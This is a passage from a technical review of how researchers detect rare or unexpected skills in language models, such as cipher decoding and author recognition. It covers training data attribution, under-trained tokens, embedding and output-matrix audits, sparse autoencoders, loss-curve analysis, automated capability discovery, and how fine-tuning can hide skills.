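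The researchers worked with four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters and scored all the training data from the period when the heads formed. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, while duplicating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect.

Many of the top samples were repetitive code or markup. One was a settings file in which several base64 strings began with the same characters. It probably helped because of this repetition, not because it showed how to decode base64, so an auditor who saw base64 near the top of such a ranking could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

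The heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without the influential samples, and they still developed when the researchers ignored 95% of the training samples in the period. A document can therefore score highly because it sped up learning, even if the model would have acquired the skill without it.

### Gradients or shared words

Influence functions require a lot of computation, so they should find sources that a simple text search would miss. Researchers usually compare them with BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a question and gives rare words more weight. Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results about which works better, but they used different corpora, questions and tasks, so the cause of the conflict is hard to identify.

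In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by first checking in which cases the models had learned something. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on all the text, and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences were among those removed. The table gives approximate results for the models trained on the most text.

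| Pattern or fact | Best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts such as the capital of Poland | At most 35% | Lower |

The design of the test explains some of these differences. The researchers took each training sentence's score for the correct version of a test sentence and subtracted its score for a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself". The two versions differ in only one word, so BM25 just finds training sentences that contain "himself". For facts, the same subtraction leaves BM25 with only the name of the answer to match. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked training sentences by their scores for the correct version alone.

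For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the gradient methods' top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. These counted as misses, but some may have helped the model guess the fact. Similarly, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to use "himself".

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect examples matter in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples and picked the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest of a Wikipedia corpus. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without similar random ones. It also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen with BM25. Some direct examples may have slipped through the filters, but the result suggests that gradients can be used to find useful text that doesn't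 look much like the skill. Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related phrases to remove, whereas this method can be used to find candidates.

### Invented facts and diluted evidence

Researchers can also teach a model something found only in documents they supply, so that they know the true source. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented functions, each of which always returns the same value, and on invented rules for sorting objects. They varied the number of documents about each fact and added distractors, which are documents worded like the test question but about something else.

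BM25 did well throughout because the functions had unique names. The gradient methods did poorly, especially when many documents taught the same fact. With one document per function, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources, but with 50 it found less than 10%. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

The researchers traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents. Usually only a few tokens carry the fact, and the rest drown them out. The standard loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

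gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log[p / (1 − p)]. If a model has learned a token so well that p is 0.99, the first gradient is only a hundredth of the second. A page that taught the model rot-13 could therefore score low precisely because the model can now decode it.

Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, the simplest gradient method found 1% of the sources without these changes, about a third with either one, and 100% with both. The log-odds also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. When they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 46% if the ranking used the log-odds and by 30% if it didn't.

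These results do not show whether gradients or text search work better in general. BM25 has an advantage when the source and the question share a distinctive word, such as an invented function name. Few of the disputed benchmarks test cases where the source and the question are worded differently.

### Errors that build up during training

Some methods follow all of training instead of looking only at the finished model. In principle, this should capture skills that develop in stages, but errors accumulate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the results of leaving an example out of one training step and rerunning the rest of training.

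The largest avoidable error arose because the formulas assumed plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Correcting this assumption raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test on GPT-2. For a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the corrected correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the size of each training step. Larger steps made the estimates worse, as did more training after the model saw the example. Random variation in the hardware had a much smaller effect.

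Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, saw the same problem while models were learning a skill. They trained small models on web text and arithmetic in four formats, including worked examples, code and single sums. The models practised multiplying and then adding, but were tested on adding and then multiplying. One model with 152 million parameters solved all 200 test problems.

Scores calculated over a full training run of a smaller model barely predicted the effect of removing data, with correlations of about 0.2. For scores calculated over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. But when the researchers changed the random seed or another setting, the new ranking of individual passages by score had almost nothing in common with the old one.

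The ranking of formats was more stable, and worked examples and single sums stood out in every run. In a separate test, the researchers continued training with one format removed at a time. The model solved none of the 200 problems when they removed worked examples, but solved 148 when they removed the same amount of random text. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so they may have taught the model how to answer as well as how to calculate. Still, the result suggests that auditors should look for the kind of document that taught a skill rather than a single document.

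### What an auditor can learn

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but that a property shared by the top documents gives researchers a hypothesis to test on new data. A plausible explanation for the ranking does not prove the hypothesis, and neither does a successful change to the data, since the change may have worked for another reason.

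One example is a project to make a model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The influence scores did not distinguish between common function words, odd tokens in harmless text, and passages that really were toxic. After separating these, the researchers suppressed about 2% of tokens during training, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

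If a skill comes from a few documents, attribution can find them only if they are among the documents scored, so an auditor gains little from scoring a small random sample. If the sources are scattered, attribution has a clearer advantage over text search, because it can point to a common pattern in documents that share few words. The auditor can then test the pattern by removing documents that fit it and retraining a small model, provided the small model can learn the skill.

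Gradient methods are a promising but untested way to connect a decoded English sentence to pages in an encoding that nobody had thought to search for. For rot-13, searching for common encoded words takes much less compute and is probably good enough. Two sentences may share few tokens even when both are encoded in base64, so a preliminary filter based on shared words could discard the pages the auditor wants.

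*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. An auditor should therefore choose the method in advance or report the results of several.

Access is the greatest obstacle for outsiders. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) replaced the original model with a substitute trained on the same data. This worked reasonably well if the substitute had the same general architecture, even at a different size, but failed with other architectures. Most language models share one architecture, the transformer, so outsiders could often meet that condition. But the researchers assumed that the auditor had the training data, which most developers of leading models do not release. For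 those models, only the developer can trace a skill to its documents. When a developer publishes a model's parameters but not its training data, outsiders can still look for signs of the skill inside the model.

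## Signs of rare skills inside the model

A developer who publishes a model also publishes its vocabulary and an embedding for each token. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training adjusts each embedding according to where its token occurs in the training data, so embeddings contain traces of that data even if the developer keeps it secret.

### Tokens the model rarely met

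Developers usually build the tokenizer before pretraining, often from a smaller and different collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token. If the string is missing from the pretraining corpus, the model never learns what the token means. The best-known of these under-trained tokens is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused some models to give bizarre replies.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe a way to find such tokens automatically. Most models have one table of embeddings for the tokens they read and another for the tokens they write. At every training step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and training lowers the scores of the wrong ones. Tokens that are never right all receive nearly the same adjustments, so their output embeddings end up pointing the same way. To measure this, the researchers average the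 output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders and byte values that never occur in UTF-8. If u is that average and eᵢ is the output embedding of token i, then

distance(i) = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that the token's embedding points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

If a model has a separate embedding table for reading input tokens, developers use the length of a token's input embedding instead. When a token never appears in the training text, only weight decay, a routine shrinking of parameters, changes its input embedding, so the embedding drifts towards zero.

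These measurements only produce a shortlist of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. The researchers then ask the model to repeat each one, with prompts that make the model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

OLMo's public training data made it possible to check the method. The measurements correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. In a repetition test of all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were already on the shortlist of 993.

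Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, but some models fell outside that range.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
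| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Models with a borrowed tokenizer did worse, as expected if the cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model OpenAI built the tokenizer for. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing such tokens by splitting the affected text differently, without changing the model.

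The method finds gaps in the training data rather than skills. A token that looks like base64 is weak evidence that the model was trained on much base64, because a tokenizer can give a string its own token based on very little text. For example, Land and Bartolo traced "BjKPZFq" and similar tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for code, to a single document of base64 strings in the tokenizer's data.

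The measurements also track the frequency of common tokens, so an outsider could in principle use them to estimate what a secret corpus contained. However, few rare skills have their own tokens. A tokenizer splits rot-13 text into short fragments that also occur in ordinary words and code, and each fragment's embedding reflects all of those uses. The method also skips tokens that hold only part of a character, such as those used to encode English written in Byzantine musical symbols.

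### The embeddings of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI released the parameters of a model called gpt-oss, but described its training data only in general terms. The model has the same tokenizer as GPT-5, so researchers could use its embeddings to help choose tokens to test on both models. That September, an independent researcher measured the length of every embedding. About 936 were very short, with lengths of around 2. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved tokens or unused byte values, which had probably never appeared in the model's training data.

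The longest embeddings were more surprising. Some belonged to words such as "accordingly" and "code", with lengths of about 245. But many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites also had lengths of about 200, as did some words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. The researcher had expected these phrases and Abkhaz words to appear rarely, if at all, in the model's training data.

The researcher tested whether OpenAI's models had learned these phrases by choosing about 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings and asking for a translation of each one four times. A model receives each phrase as a single token, without its individual characters, so it can translate the phrase reliably only if it learned the token's meaning in training. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and never translated 19 correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4 always answered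 correctly, so the phrases were not inherently hard to translate.

This is good evidence that GPT-5's training data contained some of the phrases. The phrases also appear on GitHub, in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block, so their presence does not show that OpenAI trained the model on adult websites. Tokens with more search results on GitHub were more likely to be translated correctly (a correlation of 0.45), but those tokens may simply be more common everywhere.

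One reader objected that an embedding's length reflects many things besides frequency, and that only an ablation could separate them. For example, words common in reasoning about code may have long embeddings because OpenAI trained on such text last, or because that training made unusually large adjustments. The translation results support the objection. All 49 tokens had long embeddings, but GPT-5 never recognised 19 of them, so length alone could not show which tokens the model had learned.

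A model can also learn part of what a token means. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The model seems to have learned roughly what the word meant, but not how to write it.

The analysis found a few rare strings in the training data but did not reveal an unintended skill. The evidence came mainly from questioning the models, using the embeddings to help choose the questions.

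### Auditing the output matrix before release

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes that developers examine the whole table of output embeddings before they release a model. This table, the output matrix W, turns the model's final internal activity into a score for every token. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits it into three parts:

W = U S Vᵀ

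Each column of V is a direction in the model's internal activity. The matching number in S measures how strongly that direction affects the scores, and the matching column of U shows which tokens' scores it raises. Miyashita took the 30 strongest directions in each of three models and listed the 20 tokens whose scores each direction raised most. This takes five lines of code and does not require running the model.

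In gpt-oss, the strongest direction favoured punctuation and common words such as "the", and others favoured software terms or names of categories. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the strongest favoured old English spellings with a long s, such as "myſelf". In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, several favoured Korean characters, and some favoured words that Miyashita considered too inappropriate to print. Those words were prominent before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant. Miyashita concludes that they came from pretraining and that later training did not remove them.

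Miyashita also infers that Gemma's corpus contained many old books and that Qwen's contained a lot of Korean. But Land and Bartolo had found tokens with a long s among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, and Korean characters that never occur in normal text among those of an earlier Qwen. Since the output embeddings of unused tokens point in the same direction, a large group of these tokens could produce a strong direction by itself. A cluster in the output matrix may therefore mean that the corpus contained a lot of some kind of text, or almost none. The two studies did not examine identical models, so this does not refute Miyashita's reading, but asking the models to repeat the tokens would help show which explanation is right.

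The paper also proposes a score for finding under-trained tokens:

score(v) = Σₖ Sₖ × |Uᵥₖ|

A low score means token v contributes little to the strong directions. The cutoff flagged 4.9% of the vocabulary in gpt-oss, including one well-known faulty token and many Chinese lottery phrases. In Gemma, it mostly flagged control characters and single letters. Miyashita has not yet tested the score against a labelled set of faulty tokens, so its error rate is unknown. It could also miss under-trained tokens that form a strong direction of their own, because they would score high.

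The same reader had pointed out that the weight decay argument about the gpt-oss embeddings fails if the model uses the same table for input and output. The decomposition shows that it uses separate tables. No row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value, which is about 22 for the gpt-oss output matrix, but the embeddings in the earlier analysis had lengths of up to 247.

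Developers can run the audit before release with few resources, and an unexpected cluster could suggest a kind of text to search for in the corpus. But they cannot tell from a list of favoured words whether a model can decode a cipher or identify a text's author, since those abilities depend on how the model processes whole passages.

### Features for base64

To study that processing, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few recognisable parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the formula

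x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here x̂ is the network's reconstruction of the activations x, and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current token. The full set of F features is the dictionary. If every direction has length one, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero on any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active.

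In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied this method to a small language model with a single layer. With a dictionary of 512 features, they found one feature that responded to base64. With 4,096 features, they found three:

- One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings.
- One responded mainly to digits. It made another digit less likely to follow, because the tokenizer would normally have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.
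- One responded to base64 that encodes readable text, as opposed to images or random data.

The researchers did not understand the last feature until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. They then decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text, which they did not find for the other two features.

The researchers also tested whether the model used its base64 features. Turning such a feature off made the appropriate tokens less likely, and forcing it on made the model write base64. A second model, trained from different random starting values, had a closely matching feature for letters in base64 text.

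The features show that the model could recognise base64 and continue it plausibly, but they don't show that the model could decode it. To tell encoded text from other data, a model only has to learn which chunks are common in encoded text. Still, nobody had been looking for this distinction. A corpus search needs a string to look for, but someone reading through a dictionary of features can find a property nobody had thought of. An auditor could then trace the feature to training documents, as researchers have done with induction heads.

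Features can also reveal unexpected data. One feature in the same model responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The researchers worked out from how often the feature was active that such abbreviations made up at least one in 10,000 tokens of their corpus, the Pile.

### Why the rarest skills have no feature

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using three dictionaries. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column gives the approximate number of live features.

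| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. To find out which concepts were missing, they took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They checked whether each name had a feature and counted how often it appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

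Common names usually had one and rare names usually didn't. If N is the number of live features, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was slightly below

1 / N

For the largest dictionary, that is about one token in 12 million. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features.

The penalty in the training formula helps explain this. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the average error most. A feature that helps on one token in a billion hardly changes that average, just as a rare skill hardly changes a model's average loss. If learning a feature takes a fixed number of examples, the training data has to grow in proportion to the dictionary's size.

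Rare skills can easily fall below the threshold, so a model could have one long before anyone could afford to train a dictionary large enough to find it. In the illustration based on Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could learn a skill that helps with one token in 10 billion. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary would need about 10 billion live features to include one for that skill, more than 800 times as many as in their largest dictionary.

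The way researchers count features may also hide some rare ones. A feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million, so it would usually look dead. In the 2023 study, Anthropic's researchers left out 292 of the 4,096 features because those features were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other odd properties. Most such features are probably useless, but these samples are too small to show which ones are useful.

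The threshold applies to dictionaries, and the model itself may represent much rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the effect of a concept's frequency in Claude's training data from that of its frequency in the dictionaries' training data, because the two were very similar. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

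An auditor who suspects a particular skill could train a dictionary on text with many examples of it. This would raise the concept's frequency above the threshold, but it would not help find a skill nobody had thought of.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily provide better evidence, because with enough features, some will fit a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, found that even an untrained autoencoder matched human-labelled concepts better as its dictionary grew. Researchers therefore need to subtract this chance baseline.

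### A correction for rarity

Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers train the dictionaries. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analysed a simplified case in which one feature is active on a share ρ of the inputs. Under plain gradient descent with a learning speed η, the remaining error in its direction after time t is

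error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηρt)

A feature that is active on one token in 10 million therefore takes 100,000 times as long to learn as one that is active on one token in 100. The researchers propose BeFOND, a method that rescales each adjustment to cancel the effect of a feature's frequency. They proved that all features are then learned at the same speed if the frequencies the method assumes match the real ones. In a similar simplified analysis, Adam, the usual method for training these dictionaries, removed only part of the gap.

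BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of features better than the other methods in a test on artificial data with 16,384 known features, where every answer could be checked. On Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary of about 524,000 features was trained on 50 million tokens. Using a single feature to sort text into categories gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a published dictionary of the same size trained on 8 billion tokens.

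Better training could therefore find rarer features with the same amount of data. But the evidence about rare features comes from artificial data, and the categories in the Gemma test were not chosen for their rarity. BeFOND also needs more computation for each input and cannot learn a feature that never occurs in its training sample.

### How models represent ciphers

In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues started from known ciphers and looked for the process behind them. They asked four models to write common words in ten ciphers, with examples in the prompt but no written reasoning. Each cipher had 30 prompts, and the table shows some of the scores.

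| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Rot-3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |

Leetspeak replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, so "water" becomes "w4t3r". Llama and Gemma often got only one or two characters wrong in other ciphers, but these answers counted as failures.

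The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens on the three smaller models. It applies the output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer to show which token the model would write if it stopped there. When Llama wrote "water" in leetspeak, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. The model began to break the word up at layer 28 and replaced the letters only in the last two layers. Qwen followed a similar order.

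With base64, however, Gemma went straight to the first two encoded characters, and neither the English word nor pieces of it appeared in the earlier layers. The model may have memorised the encodings of common words or chunks instead of working through the letters, but the logit lens could also have missed a step that the model represents in another form.

The researchers also tried to isolate a direction for rot-13. They took the difference between Llama's activations on encoded text and on English, and added it to layers 7 to 14 while the model answered questions. Llama often replied in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Somali instead of simply switching to rot-13. When the researchers did the same for rot-7 and rot-21 in a smaller Llama model, it often wrote in rot-13 or rot-3, the shifts common on the web.

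In both Llama models, the average representations of the ciphers were close together, and rot-13 was near several languages with little text online. Gross and colleagues suggest that the models treat ciphers somewhat like rare languages. A simpler explanation is that the direction represents text unlike ordinary English. Llama 3.1 had written none of the 30 words correctly in rot-13, so a direction that responds to a cipher is not evidence that the model can use it. The method also failed on Qwen and Gemma, where weak changes had little effect and strong ones mostly produced random text.

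Once a test has shown that a model has a skill, the logit lens can suggest how the model carries it out. The direction for rot-13 only indicates where to investigate.

### Splitting the loss curve

Features describe a finished model, but researchers can also look for the moment when a model learned something. The average loss usually falls too smoothly to show that moment. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) proposes a method called POLCA that splits the loss curve in two ways.

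It first follows the loss on each example separately. If the loss on several examples drops at the same time, they may depend on the same skill. But one example can depend on several skills, and a model can learn two skills at once. POLCA therefore also splits each change in loss by direction in weight space, the space of all possible settings of the model's parameters. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution of one training step is approximately

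⟨b, ∇L(x, θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is how steeply the example's loss rises along b, and the second is how far the step moved the parameters along b. The researchers add a correction for curvature and sum the contributions over training. This gives a separate curve for each pair of example and direction.

Suppose a training step moves the parameters by 0.1 along direction A and 0.2 along direction B. If an example's loss has a slope of −3 along A and 1 along B, the movement along A lowers the loss by 0.3 and the movement along B raises it by 0.2. The example's loss falls by only 0.1 overall, which hides the larger improvement along A.

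The researchers choose directions in which the average loss has the sharpest curvature at various points in training. They discard the directions that do not lower the loss overall, then use a program to group examples whose loss curves have similar shapes.

To test POLCA, researchers trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They tracked every digit of its answers to 1,250 sums and checked whether any group consisted mainly of digits that required carrying a 1.

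| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carrying in any group | Groups with a sudden change after the average loss levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Grouping examples by their ordinary loss separated them by digit position but not by whether they involved carrying. POLCA produced a group made up almost entirely of carrying examples, although it was given no information about carrying.

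In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of examples that shared grammatical patterns. In one group, the model was learning to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers labeled the groups partly by their own judgment after reading the examples, so the English results are more open to interpretation than the arithmetic ones.

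POLCA comes closer than the other methods to finding a skill that developers haven't named in advance, but the skills in these tests were hidden, not rare. For example, adding two random digits requires a carry 45% of the time. A skill needed for one token in a million would probably not have appeared in the 12,600 tokens of the Wikipedia test. If it had appeared once, the grouping program would probably have discarded that example as an outlier.

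The choice of directions causes a similar problem. A direction that matters only for rot-13 barely affects the average loss, so its curvature is low and POLCA would probably leave it out. The method also works with other directions, so an auditor could calculate some from a collection of unusual text and use them to study when a suspected skill developed.

POLCA also needs many copies of the model saved throughout training. In the arithmetic test, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, and measuring that often may be too expensive for a large model. Developers rarely publish such copies of their leading models, so outsiders could apply the method only to open models such as Pythia.

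## How developers look for unexpected skills before release

Most published evidence about what a new model can do comes from giving it tasks, but a benchmark contains only tasks that somebody thought to write. Nobody had a reason to test whether models could read English written in Byzantine musical symbols before Erziev found that they could, and users were the first to draw wide attention to Claude's ability to recognise authors. Developers therefore need ways to find skills that nobody has thought to test, and to tell whether a model that fails a test really lacks the skill.

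### Having a model invent the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the search. One language model, which they call the scientist, invents tasks, and another, the subject, attempts them. The same model can play both roles. Each round has five steps:

1. The scientist reads a selection of the tasks found so far. The collection starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!".
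2. It writes a new kind of task as a short program, with two examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. A program scores answers that have one correct form, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
3. It sees how the subject did and can revise the task up to five times, to fix errors or change the difficulty.
4. GPT-4o compares the task with the five most similar ones in the collection and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
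5. The subject attempts the task five times, reasoning in writing, and passes if at least 60% of the attempts succeed.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter. They fell into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, music, debugging and legal texts. About 20% of new proposals were still passing at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks.

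The researchers recruited people online to check the results. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The automatic scores were slightly too generous, and they were least reliable on the tasks that people rated very difficult. GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder when the participants judged its answers, but it hardly changed in the automatic scores. This weakness matters because developers looking for unexpected skills would especially want to trust successes on very hard tasks.

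Picking out the surprising results was harder to automate. Participants marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising often did not match the researchers' views, so the researchers chose the examples by hand.

In one surprising failure, GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. The successes are less convincing. GPT-4o may have remembered the answer to one that the researchers highlight, a version of Einstein's riddle, which is a logic puzzle about five neighbours. The researchers could not find this version online, but the one they print in full appears to be the classic zebra puzzle from the 1960s, down to the brands of cigarette. They also count as a success GPT-4o's description of an object from its front, side and top views. GPT-4o described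 a plain pyramid, but the front and side views each had a triangle on top of a square or rectangle, which suggests a block with a pyramid-shaped roof.

### Whether the search can go beyond the inventing model

A model can test for a skill it lacks if a program can check the answers. For example, a model that cannot decode rot-2 can still write code that encodes a sentence in rot-2 and compares the subject's reply with the original. Code can also cover a whole family of tasks at once, as Erziev's code did with English written in rare symbols, but the model still has to propose the family.

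The method of Lu and colleagues would work poorly on such families of tasks, because its filter discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. GPT-4, for example, could usually decode rot-3 but hardly ever rot-2. If the scientist had tried rot-2 first, the filter might have discarded a later rot-3 task, and the developer would have concluded that the model could not decode shift ciphers.

Testing other skills requires material that a model cannot invent. A test of author recognition needs unpublished texts by real people, such as the conference reviews that Desai and colleagues used. If the scientist writes an essay for the test, there is no human author to name. Open-ended tasks are hard to judge because the judge has to recognise a good answer. For example, one invented task was to design a language for a species that navigates by echoes, and it is hard to say what would count as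 failure.

The choice of scientist makes a large difference. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks for GPT-4o, 2,873 passed the filter, many of them on unusual combinations of subjects such as quantum physics and biology. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the scientist all covered similar topics. The researchers therefore recommend using several scientists rather than rerunning one, because this should find more.

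The researchers also had GPT-4o examine Llama 3 8B, a smaller model released after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o could not have read about that model's weaknesses, so the ones it found were real discoveries. However, these were failures of a weaker model, not skills that GPT-4o lacked. None of the experiments had a weak model examine a much stronger one, as a developer with a new leading model would have to do unless the new model examined itself.

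### Why a failed test does not prove absence

A model may fail a test only because it received the wrong prompt. Testers try to rule this out through elicitation, which can include writing clearer instructions, adding examples, allowing more reasoning or taking more samples. These changes can greatly affect results. For example, GPT-4o played chess better or worse depending on how the game was presented, and Claude Fable 5.2 identified little-known Reddit users far more often when it reasoned for longer.

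Whether a test finds a skill also depends on the number of attempts. If a model decodes a cipher correctly in 2% of attempts, a test with ten attempts will miss the skill 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82). Developers would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Fine-tuning on examples of a task can bring out a skill that no prompt reveals, but it can also teach the skill from scratch. Developers can test for this by fine-tuning a second model that never had the skill. If the first model improves after far fewer examples than the second, it probably had the skill already.

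### Skills that fine-tuning covers up

Before release, developers normally fine-tune a model to be a helpful assistant and to refuse some requests. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, found that in small models, fine-tuning usually hides a skill without removing it. Testing only the finished assistant may therefore miss skills the model still has.

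In their main experiment, they pretrained models on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. The models learned tasks such as counting how often "a" occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one.

Models that learned this shortcut often seemed to have lost the ability to count "a". But if the fine-tuning had made only small adjustments, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. A simple classifier could also recover the correct count from the model's internal activity. The researchers call such a small change on top of an existing skill a wrapper.

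The researchers also retrained the models to count "a". If "b" had been common in pretraining, the models recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. If "b" had made up only 0.1% of the pretraining examples, recovery took about 3,000 steps. Comparison models that had learned to count "b" but never "a" needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with larger adjustments at each step.

A second experiment used models that write simple children's stories. The researchers pretrained them on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table compares a model fine-tuned with the method that suppressed twists most with a model pretrained on stories without any.

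| Training steps to restore twists | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, both models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, so an ordinary test would have rated them the same. They differed after only 30 steps. The percentages are probably based on few stories, since another model went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%. Still, all the models pretrained on twists regained the skill faster than the comparison model.

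These models were tiny, and larger changes during fine-tuning damaged the original skill more, so the heavier training that commercial models receive may damage some skills. A developer would still be wise to test the model before training it to be an assistant, and to fine-tune it briefly on any skill that seems to be missing. These checks can reveal only skills the developer already suspects.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

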